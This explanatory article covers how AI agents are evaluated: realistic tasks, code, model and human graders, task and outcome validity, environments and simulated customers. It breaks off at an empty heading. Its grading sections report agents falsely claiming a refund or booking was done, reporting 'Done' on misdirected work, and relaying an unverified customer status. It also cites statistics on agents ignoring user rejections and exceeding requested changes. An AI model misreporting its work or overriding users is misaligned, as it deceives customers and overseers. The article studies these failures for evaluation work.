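# Evaluating AI agents: realistic test environments and combined automated and human grading

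## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, editing files, sending messages or issuing payments. An agent evaluation tests such a system by giving it a task in a setting where its actions have effects, then judging what it did. Companies run these tests before they release an agent or move it to a new model. Researchers also publish collections of tests, called benchmarks, so that others can compare systems on the same tasks.

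*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) surveys existing definitions of AI agents and finds that many researchers treat being an agent as a matter of degree. In their view, a system is more of an agent when its environment is complex, when it works with little supervision, and when the language model's output determines what the system does next.

An agent runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, giving the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software interrupts the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model is working from, and lets the model continue. In *Agent Evaluation*, written for practitioners, cameronrwolfe describes the loop as running until it meets an exit condition and control returns to a person or another agent.

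### How it differs from testing answers

In many tests of language models, the model answers a question and a program compares the answer with a key. An agent has to complete a whole task, which changes the test in several ways.

An agent evaluation can run much longer than a model evaluation, because an agent may take dozens of steps where a model gives one reply. Each step costs money. Kapoor and colleagues cite a programming agent whose developers capped each run at $4, which at the time bought hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

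The environment also changes as the agent works, so a wrong action can make the rest of the task impossible, unlike a wrong exam answer, which leaves the later questions unchanged. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) give an example from *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve the simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to include both items in that exchange. The agent instead exchanged one item straight away, and the other could no longer be exchanged.

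Errors also compound when they change what the customer does. An agent that misquotes a price may lead a customer to cancel an order she would have kept, and the agent then correctly carries out the wrong request. In spoken conversations, these errors can start with a single misheard letter. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the current successor to its earlier τ-bench, includes telephone calls. Sierra reports that once an agent mishears a name or an email address while verifying the caller's identity, everything after that goes wrong.

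Finally, there is usually more than one good way to do a task, including ways the test's designer did not foresee. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. By Anthropic's account, the customer got a better result than the designers had planned, but the test marked the attempt as a failure.

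### One refund, from start to grade

Anthropic's article also names the parts of an evaluation, and a refund task from τ-bench has all of them.

A *task* is one test, consisting of a starting situation, an instruction and success criteria. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis has received an order from an online shop. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. If she must choose, she wants the option that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

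The *environment* is everything the agent can act on, which can include files, programs, websites, data and simulated people. Here it consists of the shop's database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders; fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database; and Mei Davis. A second language model plays her, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The instruction includes what she wants and something about her mood: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

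An agent evaluation uses two layers of software. The *agent harness* is the software that lets the model call tools and act over many steps. The *evaluation harness* sets up the database and the customer, runs the test, records it and applies the grading. As Anthropic points out, the evaluation tests the model and the agent harness together, so the score doesn't measure the model alone.

A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators usually run several trials of each task. A good trial of this task would go roughly as follows.

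The agent looks up the customer by name and postcode with the tool `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, then reads her order with `get_order_details`. Order #W2890441 has the status "delivered" and includes a blue steel water bottle at $54.04. The agent looks up the cheapest beds and chairs. It explains that she can have either the return, which would refund $54.04, or the exchange, which would refund $41.64. She picks the return. The shop's policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything, so it lists them, and she agrees. The agent then makes the only call that alters the database, `return_delivered_order_items`, with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card as the refund method. The order's status changes to "return requested". The agent tells her so, she has no more requests, and the trial ends.

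The *transcript* is the full record of the messages, the tool calls and whatever the environment returned. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, and any work product, such as a report or a program. For Mei Davis, the outcome is an order with a changed status.

Suppose that in another trial the agent does everything the same until she says yes, but then skips the call and reports that the refund is done.

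| | The agent makes the return | The agent only announces it |
|---|---|---|
| Order status at the start | delivered | delivered |
| Calls that read data | customer, order, product prices | the same |
| Calls that change data | `return_delivered_order_items`, for the bottle | none |
| Closing claim | "Your return is requested and $54.04 will go to your card." | "Your refund is done." |
| Order status at the end | return requested | delivered |
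| Grade from the database | pass | fail |

The two conversations could read almost alike, and the customer would notice nothing wrong until the money failed to arrive. The transcript includes the line "Your refund is done", but whether that is true depends on a record stored elsewhere. In this shop, the line would be slightly false even after a perfect trial, because the customer still has to send the bottle back.

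Agents often make such unfounded claims when they fail. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) sorted 1,730 failed trials from a later version of τ-bench by their closing messages. In 47% of the failed retail trials and 45% of the failed airline trials, the agent claimed to have completed something that the database did not confirm. These shares are approximate because a program sorted the messages by matching phrases, though human reviewers agreed with its labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. In a third domain, telephone support, the share was only 3%. This may be because the simulated customer there can independently check the state of things, but Advani cautions that one such domain cannot establish the cause.

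An agent can also act on its own unfounded claim. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights through a web browser. The agent clicked, then declared success without taking the snapshot that would have shown the resulting page. It then created two real calendar events for the flights and marked them "confirmed".

A claim can also mislead without being plainly false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The agent had completed each of those steps, but it had uploaded the work to a different place from the one the requested change was tracking, so the person who asked for it had received nothing.

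### What each kind of grader can judge

A *grader* is whatever scores a trial. There are three kinds, and a single task can use all of them.

A *code check* is a grader written as a program, such as a unit test or a database query. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it verifies only the conditions its author wrote into it.

A *model grader* is a language model that scores an outcome or a transcript, usually using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. It can grade free text and open-ended work, but it may give the same trial different scores if run again, and its scores need to be compared with human judgement before anyone relies on them.

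A person can grade too, ideally someone who knows the work. Anthropic treats expert judgement as the standard for calibrating model graders, but it is slow and expensive.

For the water bottle, τ-bench relies on code. Its score for a trial is

r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". A trial passes only if both hold. The agent that merely announces the refund gets 0 for the first factor however well it writes, and it makes no difference in what order a successful agent looked things up.

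This check cannot establish that Mei Davis said yes. An agent that issued the return without asking her would leave the database in the same state, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful trial. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of telephone agents, grades the conversation and the tool calls together because the final database cannot show whether the agent disclosed protected information or took a prohibited route to the right result.

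A model grader can check such points if it is given the transcript and the policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, organise this work as comparisons between what an agent saw, said and did, and what the policy required. In the water bottle case, the grader would check whether the $54.04 in the agent's message matches the order record, whether the agent described the rule about returns and exchanges correctly, whether the user said yes before the agent made the call that changed the database, and whether the closing message matches the calls the agent made.

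In one of their airline cases, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as regular, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The task required the database to stay unchanged, and it did, so the trial passed. The colleague would have started from a false statement that appeared to have been checked.

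A human grader can answer the same questions and also notice things that nobody thought to put in a rubric. For example, the explanation of the two options may have been accurate but too long for an upset customer who wants to be brief, or a sensible shop assistant might have mentioned something else about the order. A human grader can also find faults in the test itself by reading a trial marked as failed and seeing that the agent did well.

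Anthropic's example of a refund evaluation combines several of these. One piece of code checks whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and another checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A rubric covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the company's policy. Anthropic includes this many graders to illustrate the options, and says that practical evaluations usually need fewer.

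### The two links between an ability and a score

People read a score as evidence of an ability, in this case the ability to handle refunds under a shop's rules. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, break that inference into two links:

ability ⇔ task solved ⇔ grader reports success

*Task validity* means that the task can be solved if, and only if, the agent has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if, and only if, the task was solved. Because each is an "if and only if" condition, each can fail in two ways.

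The example would lose task validity if Mei Davis's order were still on its way and she demanded a refund for the bottle now. The policy allows returns only after delivery, so a good agent would refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that sent an empty reply would also leave the database unchanged, and would pass without having read the policy, the order or even the request. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks were deliberately impossible in this way. An agent that did nothing would have scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, scored about 35%.

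Outcome validity fails if the grader accepts only some of the correct results. In the delivered-order example, the customer's profile might list a gift card as well as a credit card, with the policy permitting a refund to either. If her instruction doesn't specify which, the simulated customer may ask for the gift card in one trial and the credit card in the next. The expected database shows the refund going to the credit card, so an agent that follows her wishes and the policy will fail whenever she picks the gift card. This is a *false fail*, a successful trial graded as a failure. The opposite error is a *false pass*, as with the return issued without her consent.

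Yao and colleagues foresaw the problem with payment methods. They ran trial conversations and rewrote the customers' instructions until they believed each task had only one possible final database. Some mistakes remained, and Sierra has since corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous wording in the older airline, retail and telephone-support tasks.

It is not always obvious whether the task or the grader is at fault. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent to illustrate poor task validity when they define their terms, but their list of findings treats it as a failure of the outcome checks, and both readings make sense. If solving the task means leaving the database unchanged, the agent's empty reply solved it, and the task was a poor test of the ability. If solving it means correctly refusing the customer's request, the empty reply did not solve it, and the grader was wrong to pass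 it. The designer has to decide what counts as solving the task before anyone can tell which part needs repair.

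## Choosing tasks that resemble real work

A test with sound tasks and graders can still be a poor guide to how an agent will do in a job, because its score covers only the tasks it includes. Benchmark builders often call their tasks realistic, but the word has at least three meanings, and a set of tasks can be realistic in one sense and not in the others.

Resembling real work can mean that the task occurs in real work. Customers ask shops to take back water bottles, for example. It can also mean that the set contains each kind of work in the right proportion. Each of the many impossible requests in τ-bench's airline tasks is plausible, but an airline that seldom receives such requests could not use the total score to predict its agent's success rate. Finally, it can mean that the instructions are as incomplete as real ones. People leave out what they expect a colleague to know or find out,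 whereas test writers usually try to include everything.

### Tasks written by professionals

One way to get tasks is to ask people to write them from their own jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale for OpenAI in *GDPval*. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To find which occupations were mostly digital, they had a language model label each task listed for an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

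OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years in the occupation (14 on average) and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each expert wrote a request, often with files attached, and supplied a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

Each of the 1,320 tasks had at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the task's occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Another expert then worked with the task's author until it was good enough. Language models also screened submissions for faults, such as missing files or work that appeared to take only five minutes, but the experts could overrule them.

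The result is strong evidence that the tasks occur in real work. Experts rated their representativeness at 4.43 out of 5 on average, although at least one task got a 1. But the set does not reflect the proportions of real work. Every occupation has 30 tasks, however many people work in it, so a plain average over the set gives each occupation equal weight. The 220-task subset that OpenAI published also has thin coverage within occupations, touching 208 of the 1,470 job tasks that OpenAI counted in O*NET, or about 14%.

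### Finished projects bought from freelancers

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, based most of their tasks on work that freelancers had already completed instead of writing the tasks themselves. They bought 550 projects from 358 freelancers, at an average price of $41. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the product that the freelancer delivered. Clients had paid for most of these projects, so there is little doubt that somebody wanted the work done.

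They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped the categories that didn't suit a repeatable test:

| Reason for dropping work | Example |
|---|---|
| It needs physical labour | local photography |
| It needs conversation with the client | tutoring |
| It needs a team | project management |
| It has no defined end | long-term contractor roles |
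| It touches a client's live service | testing a client's website |
| It collects data from sites that forbid bots or have little traffic | some web scraping |
| Nobody can judge the result straight away | improving a site's search ranking |
| The reviewers' web viewer cannot display the product | desktop applications |
| It exposes personal information | most legal work |
| AI systems can already do much of it | content writing |

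This left 43 categories according to the paper's main text, or 45 according to its appendix. The team then screened the individual projects. Each had to be complete, with no information needed beyond the brief and the files. The freelancer's product had to be acceptable to a reasonable client, and the viewer had to be able to show it. The team replaced company names and logos with invented ones, blurred clients' faces and put every brief into the same three-part format, while keeping close to the client's wording.

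The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. It contains fewer than half of the freelancers' 550 projects, plus some from other sources, including work the team found online and got permission to use.

The surviving projects have an average completion time of 28.9 hours, close to that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. Their mix of project types is less representative of the market. Mazeika and colleagues compare it with Upwork's list of categories, but acknowledge that the jobs people actually post lean more towards software.

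The last row of the table affects the score in the opposite direction from most of the others. Removing tutoring and project management probably raises the score, because agents would do some of that work badly, while removing content writing lowers it, because they do that work well. The score therefore can't be corrected simply by moving it up or down.

In 2025, human reviewers found the work of Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, at least as good as the freelancer's in 2.5% of projects. On GDPval in the same year, experts judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of cases. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this gap, though the agents and the grading also differed. GDPval has more documents and analysis, while the Remote Labor Index has more video, 3D models, audio and architecture. Both can reasonably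 be called realistic, but they give very different impressions of how much work AI could take over.

Another advantage of bought projects is that models are less likely to have seen them. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, took its tasks from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, as a result, every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. Such a model has information that the instruction doesn't contain, which helps most when the instruction is too vague to pass the tests by following it alone. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private for this reason.

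### Tasks cut from the records of deployed agents

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both start from work that people did. Once agents are in use, their records are another source of tasks, and they include the instructions users typed and the trouble the agents got into. Some systems, such as REAP and SWE-Together, rebuild a runnable task from a recorded session. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a simpler method that cuts the record off just before the agent went wrong and prompts another model for the next step.

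The TraceDance study used 252,557 sessions from six weeks of use. About 75,000 came from Claude Code, a programming agent, and the rest from OpenClaw, an agent used for messages, scheduling and finding information. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour in ordinary language, and TraceDance looks for a matching entry in a catalogue of known behaviours. If it finds none, it writes a new search program. The program scans the sessions for signs such as error messages, keywords or a suspicious order of events. A cheap language model then reads only the matches and confirms or rejects them.

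The search program greatly reduces the amount of reading needed. For an average successful request, it made about 128,000 session scans and left 706 candidates for the cheap model, which led to 40 finished test cases. In a comparison on three behaviours, with a budget of 10 million tokens, this method found an average of 57 confirmed sessions, compared with 37 for a keyword filter and 17 for the cheap model reading sessions directly.

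One test case comes from a scheduled job that told an agent to check the prices of three stocks and alert its owner if any moved by more than 3%. The agent tried to install a software library, but the installation failed. The error message listed several remedies, including a virtual environment, which is a separate folder for a project's libraries. The agent used none of them. It added an option to the same command and got the same error. The test case gives a model the record up to and including the first error. Kimi K3 then created a virtual environment and passed the test, while Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the libraries were already installed and failed the test.

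Nothing runs after the model's reply, so evaluators can use sessions that depended on private code or internal tools without rebuilding either. But the grade then rests on a single step, and Opus might have created the virtual environment on its next turn. Replies that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other replies to the same records. Min and colleagues present this as an association, and a one-step test cannot distinguish a model that plans and then acts well from one that only plans.

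TraceDance fulfilled 102 of the 107 requests it should have been able to fulfil, and produced 4,125 test cases. Two annotators independently examined the same 100 sampled cases. Both confirmed in 84 cases that the record showed the requested behaviour. They disagreed on 11, both rejected 4, and both found too little information in 1. A developer who uses such a set should therefore expect about one case in six to be doubtful.

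Three language models grade each reply from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and a reply passes if their average is at least 4. On the 84 confirmed cases, this panel agreed with the annotators on pass or fail 81.0% of the time, which is also how often the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators passed only 16.7% of the replies, so a grader that failed every reply would have agreed with them more often, 83.3% of the time.

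Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.40 between the panel and the annotators, and 0.31 between the annotators themselves. The panel is about as consistent with people as people are with each other, but neither figure is high. The panel is also more lenient, since the human verdict was a pass for only 44.7% of the replies that the panel passed.

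Nine leading models passed 26.7% of the cases on average. They did much better when the next step only had to be a correctly formed tool call (67.9%) than when they had to check something before going on (8.1%). That ordering held under every passing rule that Min and colleagues tried, so it is more trustworthy than the rates. In 57.0% of the failed replies, the model avoided the unwanted behaviour but still fell short of the rubric.

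Every case comes from a moment when an agent had already gone wrong, so the set contains hardly any of the routine work that agents mostly do. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often agents misbehave.

### Starting with a few known failures

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Good sources include the bug tracker, the support queue, and the checks that developers already make by hand before each release. Anthropic suggests giving priority to the failures that affect users most. A small set is enough early in development because each change to the agent tends to have a large effect. A more mature agent needs more tasks, and harder ones, to reveal smaller effects.

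Such a set has the same bias as TraceDance. If an agent fails on 2% of its requests and its developers build their test entirely from those failures, the agent might score close to zero while doing well in practice. The test can show whether a repair worked, but it can't measure the agent's success rate on the job.

The support queue also contains only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. A customer will probably complain if a refund never arrives, but may never find out that the agent disclosed their address to a stranger. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse and leans towards severe problems, so a team that relies on complaints alone will miss many of the less obvious failures.

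### What the filters take out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index collected their tasks very differently, but they exclude some of the same kinds of work. GDPval leaves out work that depends on communication between people, proprietary software, personal information or extensive tacit knowledge, which is what experienced workers know but haven't written down. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves conversation, teamwork, live services, results that take time to appear or file formats that its viewer can't show.

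Each exclusion has a sensible reason, often that the work is hard to repeat or grade. A conversation goes differently each time and needs someone to play the other side. Changes in a website's search ranking take too long to appear for graders to score them the same day. Reviewers can't assess files they can't open, and outsiders can't fairly mark an agent down for missing something that only one company's staff know.

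The result is a selection bias toward tasks that supply all the information needed and whose product someone can judge at once. These tasks are probably also easier to hand over to an agent, so scores on them are likely to overstate how well it would do the whole job. The exclusion of content writing shows that the bias can also make scores understate performance. Mazeika and colleagues caution that an AI system scoring 100% on their benchmark might still do worse than people at the kinds of work it omits.

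A shop might hire a consultant to improve its search ranking. She asks the owner which products matter most, gets access to the site, makes some changes, waits a few weeks and adjusts them. The Remote Labor Index's criteria would exclude this job for several reasons. A test designer could still test part of it by supplying ten web pages and asking for a list of improvements. That task is realistic in that consultants do write such lists, but it leaves out the questions, the waiting and the adjustments.

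Collecting tasks from agents' records avoids some of these exclusions but introduces another, because TraceDance can only find behaviour that leaves a trace a program can detect. To measure what this misses, Min and colleagues had the cheap model read sessions directly for three behaviours, then checked how many of the confirmed cases the search program also found. The program found all 8 cases in which an agent overwrote a whole file after an editing conflict, 31 of 41 in which an agent ignored an explicit correction, and 42 of 67 in which an agent gave false reassurance about an unresolved problem. The false reassurances it missed included some about problems that the user had described but that had produced no error message.

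A company testing its own agent can measure how many real requests its test leaves out. It can take a random sample of last month's requests, count how many it can't turn into tasks, and report that the score covers only the rest. If a third of the sample can't be used because the agent would have to ask the customer something, the score doesn't measure how well the agent handles those requests.

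### How much to leave out of the instruction

Expert graders rated 89% of GDPval tasks as well specified by the standards of their occupation and 8% as underspecified. Patwardhan and colleagues list the thoroughness of the instructions as a limitation, because in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is.

They tested how much the context in the prompts matters by writing shorter versions, which averaged 42% of the original length. These left out where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what format the product should have. OpenAI's GPT-5 then did the tasks and human experts graded the results. The model did worse than with the full prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

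The experiment tested only GPT-5 and used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates are not comparable with GDPval's main results. It also removed several kinds of information at once, so the drop in performance may reflect both real weaknesses, such as failing to find the right figures in a spreadsheet, and much less serious ones, such as not choosing the layout the client wanted when nobody had mentioned it. The result supports the claim that testing with complete prompts overstates how well GPT-5 would do with hurried ones, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the drop was the model's fault.

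The Remote Labor Index goes further by including the sentence "Do not ask any questions" in its standard prompt for agents. A freelancer with the same brief could have asked the client to clarify anything vague.

Making tasks realistic seems to conflict with good test design. Anthropic advises that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a trial. It cites a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it. The tests looked for the script in one particular place, so an agent could fail even if its script was perfect.

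The two aims are compatible if the designer is careful about what to omit. An instruction can leave out where the sales figures are if they are in one of the attached files, or the customer's preferred refund method if the agent can ask her. It should not leave out a file location that the agent has no way to discover, unless the grader accepts any reasonable choice. The designer can check the shortened instruction by giving it to a second expert, with the same files and the same people to ask. If the expert can't complete the task, the designer has removed too much.

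### Tasks in which the agent should hold back

Task sets drawn from a list of things an agent should do also rarely include cases where it should do nothing. Anthropic met this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude assistant. If every test question requires a search, an agent that searches for everything gets full marks, and developers who tune the agent to the test will push it toward searching every time. Anthropic therefore included questions that the model should look up, such as the weather, and others that it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

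A mistake does more harm when the action is hard to undo than when it only wastes a search. The TraceDance results suggest that models need to be tested on such actions. The nine models responded acceptably in 36.5% of cases where a user had rejected an action, and they kept changes within what the user had asked for in 18.5% of cases where that was the right course.

When a task tests whether an agent will hold back from acting, the agent can easily pass for the wrong reason, as the do-nothing agent did on τ-bench's impossible airline tasks. Designers can guard against this by writing pairs of tasks that differ in one fact. In one version, Mei Davis asks for a refund on a water bottle that has arrived. In the other, the bottle is still on its way, so the shop's policy forbids the refund. An agent that always issues refunds, or never does, will fail one of the two. To pass both reliably,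 the agent has to look up the order and apply the policy.

Pairing gives the set equal numbers of each kind of task, which is unlikely to match the mix of requests the shop really gets. The designer should therefore report the two pass rates separately. A shop that knows how often customers ask for refunds too early can then weight the two rates by its own figures.

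## Building the environment

An agent needs an environment in which to do its tasks. For a refund task, a small database, some tools and a customer are enough. An office task may need a whole desktop computer with its programs and files. It is often hard to make the environment resemble the one where the agent will work and also start every trial of a task from the same point.

In every trial, the evaluation harness sets the starting state, supplies tools and data, runs the agent, captures the final state, and resets everything. This is easy in τ-bench's shop because everything the agent can change is in one small database. The harness loads a fresh copy for each trial, lets the agent and the simulated customer talk until they finish, and keeps the final database for the grader.

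Larger environments need more care. Before the trial, the designer has to specify which version of each program to use, since code that is correct for one version may fail on another. During the trial, a limit on turns or time stops an agent that is stuck, but a tight limit also fails an agent that works correctly but slowly. Zhu and colleagues point out that the tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, have fixed time limits, so the same work could pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one.

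After the trial, the harness can grade only what it saved. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop computer, uses scripts to inspect files, program settings, databases and on-screen elements. But the scripts check only the parts that matter to the task, as Zhu and colleagues note, so an agent could do damage elsewhere on the machine without losing marks. Resetting the environment is simpler because OSWorld runs in virtual machines, simulated computers that the harness can discard and replace.

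### Copied websites, live websites and invented tools

Many agents work on websites that belong to somebody else, and one way to test them is to run a copy of the site. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, includes a copy of the discussion site Reddit. The agent can post, edit and delete there without affecting anybody, and the harness can restart the site from the same state each time. The designer can also check the site's own records, which they couldn't see on someone else's site. Anthropic gives the example of checking those records to confirm that an order exists, instead of trusting the confirmation page.

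A copy, though, lacks the real site's other users and constant content changes, and it may also lack the site's login checks and defences against bots. It also becomes outdated, so a test built on a copy from 2023 still measures how well an agent uses the web as it was in 2023.

A live website avoids all of this, and nobody has to build it, but it can change at any time. Some of OSWorld's tasks use live pages, and its graders find the relevant parts of a page by their labels in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. They estimate that this lowered the score of one leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause, and it assumes that the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

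On research tasks, the right answer can change when the web page does. A question about a company's latest revenue has a new answer every quarter, and an agent that finds it will be marked wrong if the grader still uses the old one.

A third option is to have a language model invent the tools' replies. When the agent looks up an order, for example, the model writes a plausible record. This takes little work to set up, and it allows tests of tools that would be dangerous or expensive to run for real. But because there is no database behind the replies, the model may describe an order as pending in one reply and delivered in the next, and a second trial may get different replies to the same calls. There is also no final state to inspect, so the grader has to work from the transcript.

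Recording real tool replies keeps more of the realism. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs an agent once against its real tools and saves every reply. In later runs, it returns the saved reply to any call with the same tool, inputs and place in the sequence, so those replies don't change between runs. But the recording covers only the calls the agent made in the first run, and AgentCheck sends any other call to the live tool.

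### Whether to freeze the environment

Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers freeze the environment when they publish a benchmark and avoid relying on outside websites that keep changing. This is clearly right for comparing agents. If a website changes between one agent's test in March and another's in June, nobody can tell whether the agents or the site caused the difference in scores.

Live testing suits a company that is about to deploy an agent on supplier websites and wants to know whether it can cope with those sites as they are this week, including new layouts, slow pages and unexpected pop-ups. A frozen test removes these difficulties by design, so it can't measure how the agent handles them.

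A developer can use both a frozen test set and a live one. The frozen set shows whether a new version of the agent is better than the old one. A smaller live set, run on the same day for both versions, shows whether the improvement carries over to live sites. Before testing agents on the live set, the developer should run the reference solution, the known correct way to do each task. If it fails, the site has changed, and the developer has to drop the task from that day's score for every agent.

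### Simulated customers and colleagues

Real people are even harder to hold constant than websites, so most tests of conversation use a model to play the person. In τ-bench, the model reads the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message. It costs little and is always available, so evaluators can simulate the same customer hundreds of times. Two studies from 2026 tested whether it behaves like a real customer by replacing it with people.

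In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept the agent the same (GPT-4o) and changed only the model that played the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulated customer alone produced a gap of about nine points, which would look like real progress in a comparison of two agents.

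They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To choose these, they ran each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average success rate with simulated customers is therefore 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%, but this average includes larger errors in opposite directions that partly cancel out. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

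To stop such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues use a version of expected calibration error (ECE), which adds up the sizes of the gaps:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated customersᵢ|

Here i is the difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of human trials at that level. For the American participants, the result was 15.1 points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the tasks were selected. An agent with a true success rate of 15% will fail a task five times out of five in 44% of cases. So the agent could sometimes solve some of the tasks at the 0% level, and new trials with simulated customers would also have scored above zero. Selection can't explain the gap at the 60% level, because chance should have moved those tasks up towards the retail average of about 68%. But each level has only three tasks, so one odd task could have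 a large effect.

The errors also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers also matched the Black speakers less closely, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the white speakers. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, though that comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A shop that tests its agent only on simulated customers would not find out that the agent serves some real customers worse than others.

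In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 451 people and 31 simulators on all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Three groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

Zhou and colleagues found that the simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their details at the start, while people revealed theirs gradually. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to push back. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above what it achieves with people.

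To summarise the comparison, they built an index from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 compare how simulated and real customers write, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. Each averages several measures, calculated as 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulators' figure and H is the people's. For example, if people expressed doubt in 10% of their messages and a simulator did so in 5%, that measure would be 67. ECE also compares success rates, but on a scale from 0 to 1. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

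The groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and neither were models trained for it. Four models trained specifically to simulate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the 69.5 scored by Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model.

The index gives writing style as much weight as success rates. On style, the best simulator in the paper's main results scored 60.8, compared with 87.4 for people. But on success rates, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.096, only slightly above the 0.081 between groups of people, while GPT-5.1's was 0.172. A developer who only needs a success rate may therefore do reasonably well with the right simulator, even if its messages don't sound human.

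Simulated customers are less useful for judging how pleasant the agent was to deal with. When Zhou and colleagues gave simulated and human customers the same survey, the simulated customers consistently rated the agent higher. GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded the human ratings by 18% of the rating scale for overall quality and by 55% for human-likeness.

Both studies probably understate how much simulated users differ from real customers. The participants were volunteers and paid recruits who read an instruction and played a part. None had lost a parcel or was waiting for their own money, so the studies compare models with people who were also playing a role. The practical lesson for developers is to run the test with more than one simulator, report the spread of results, and have people do a sample of the tasks.

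### How much the person takes part

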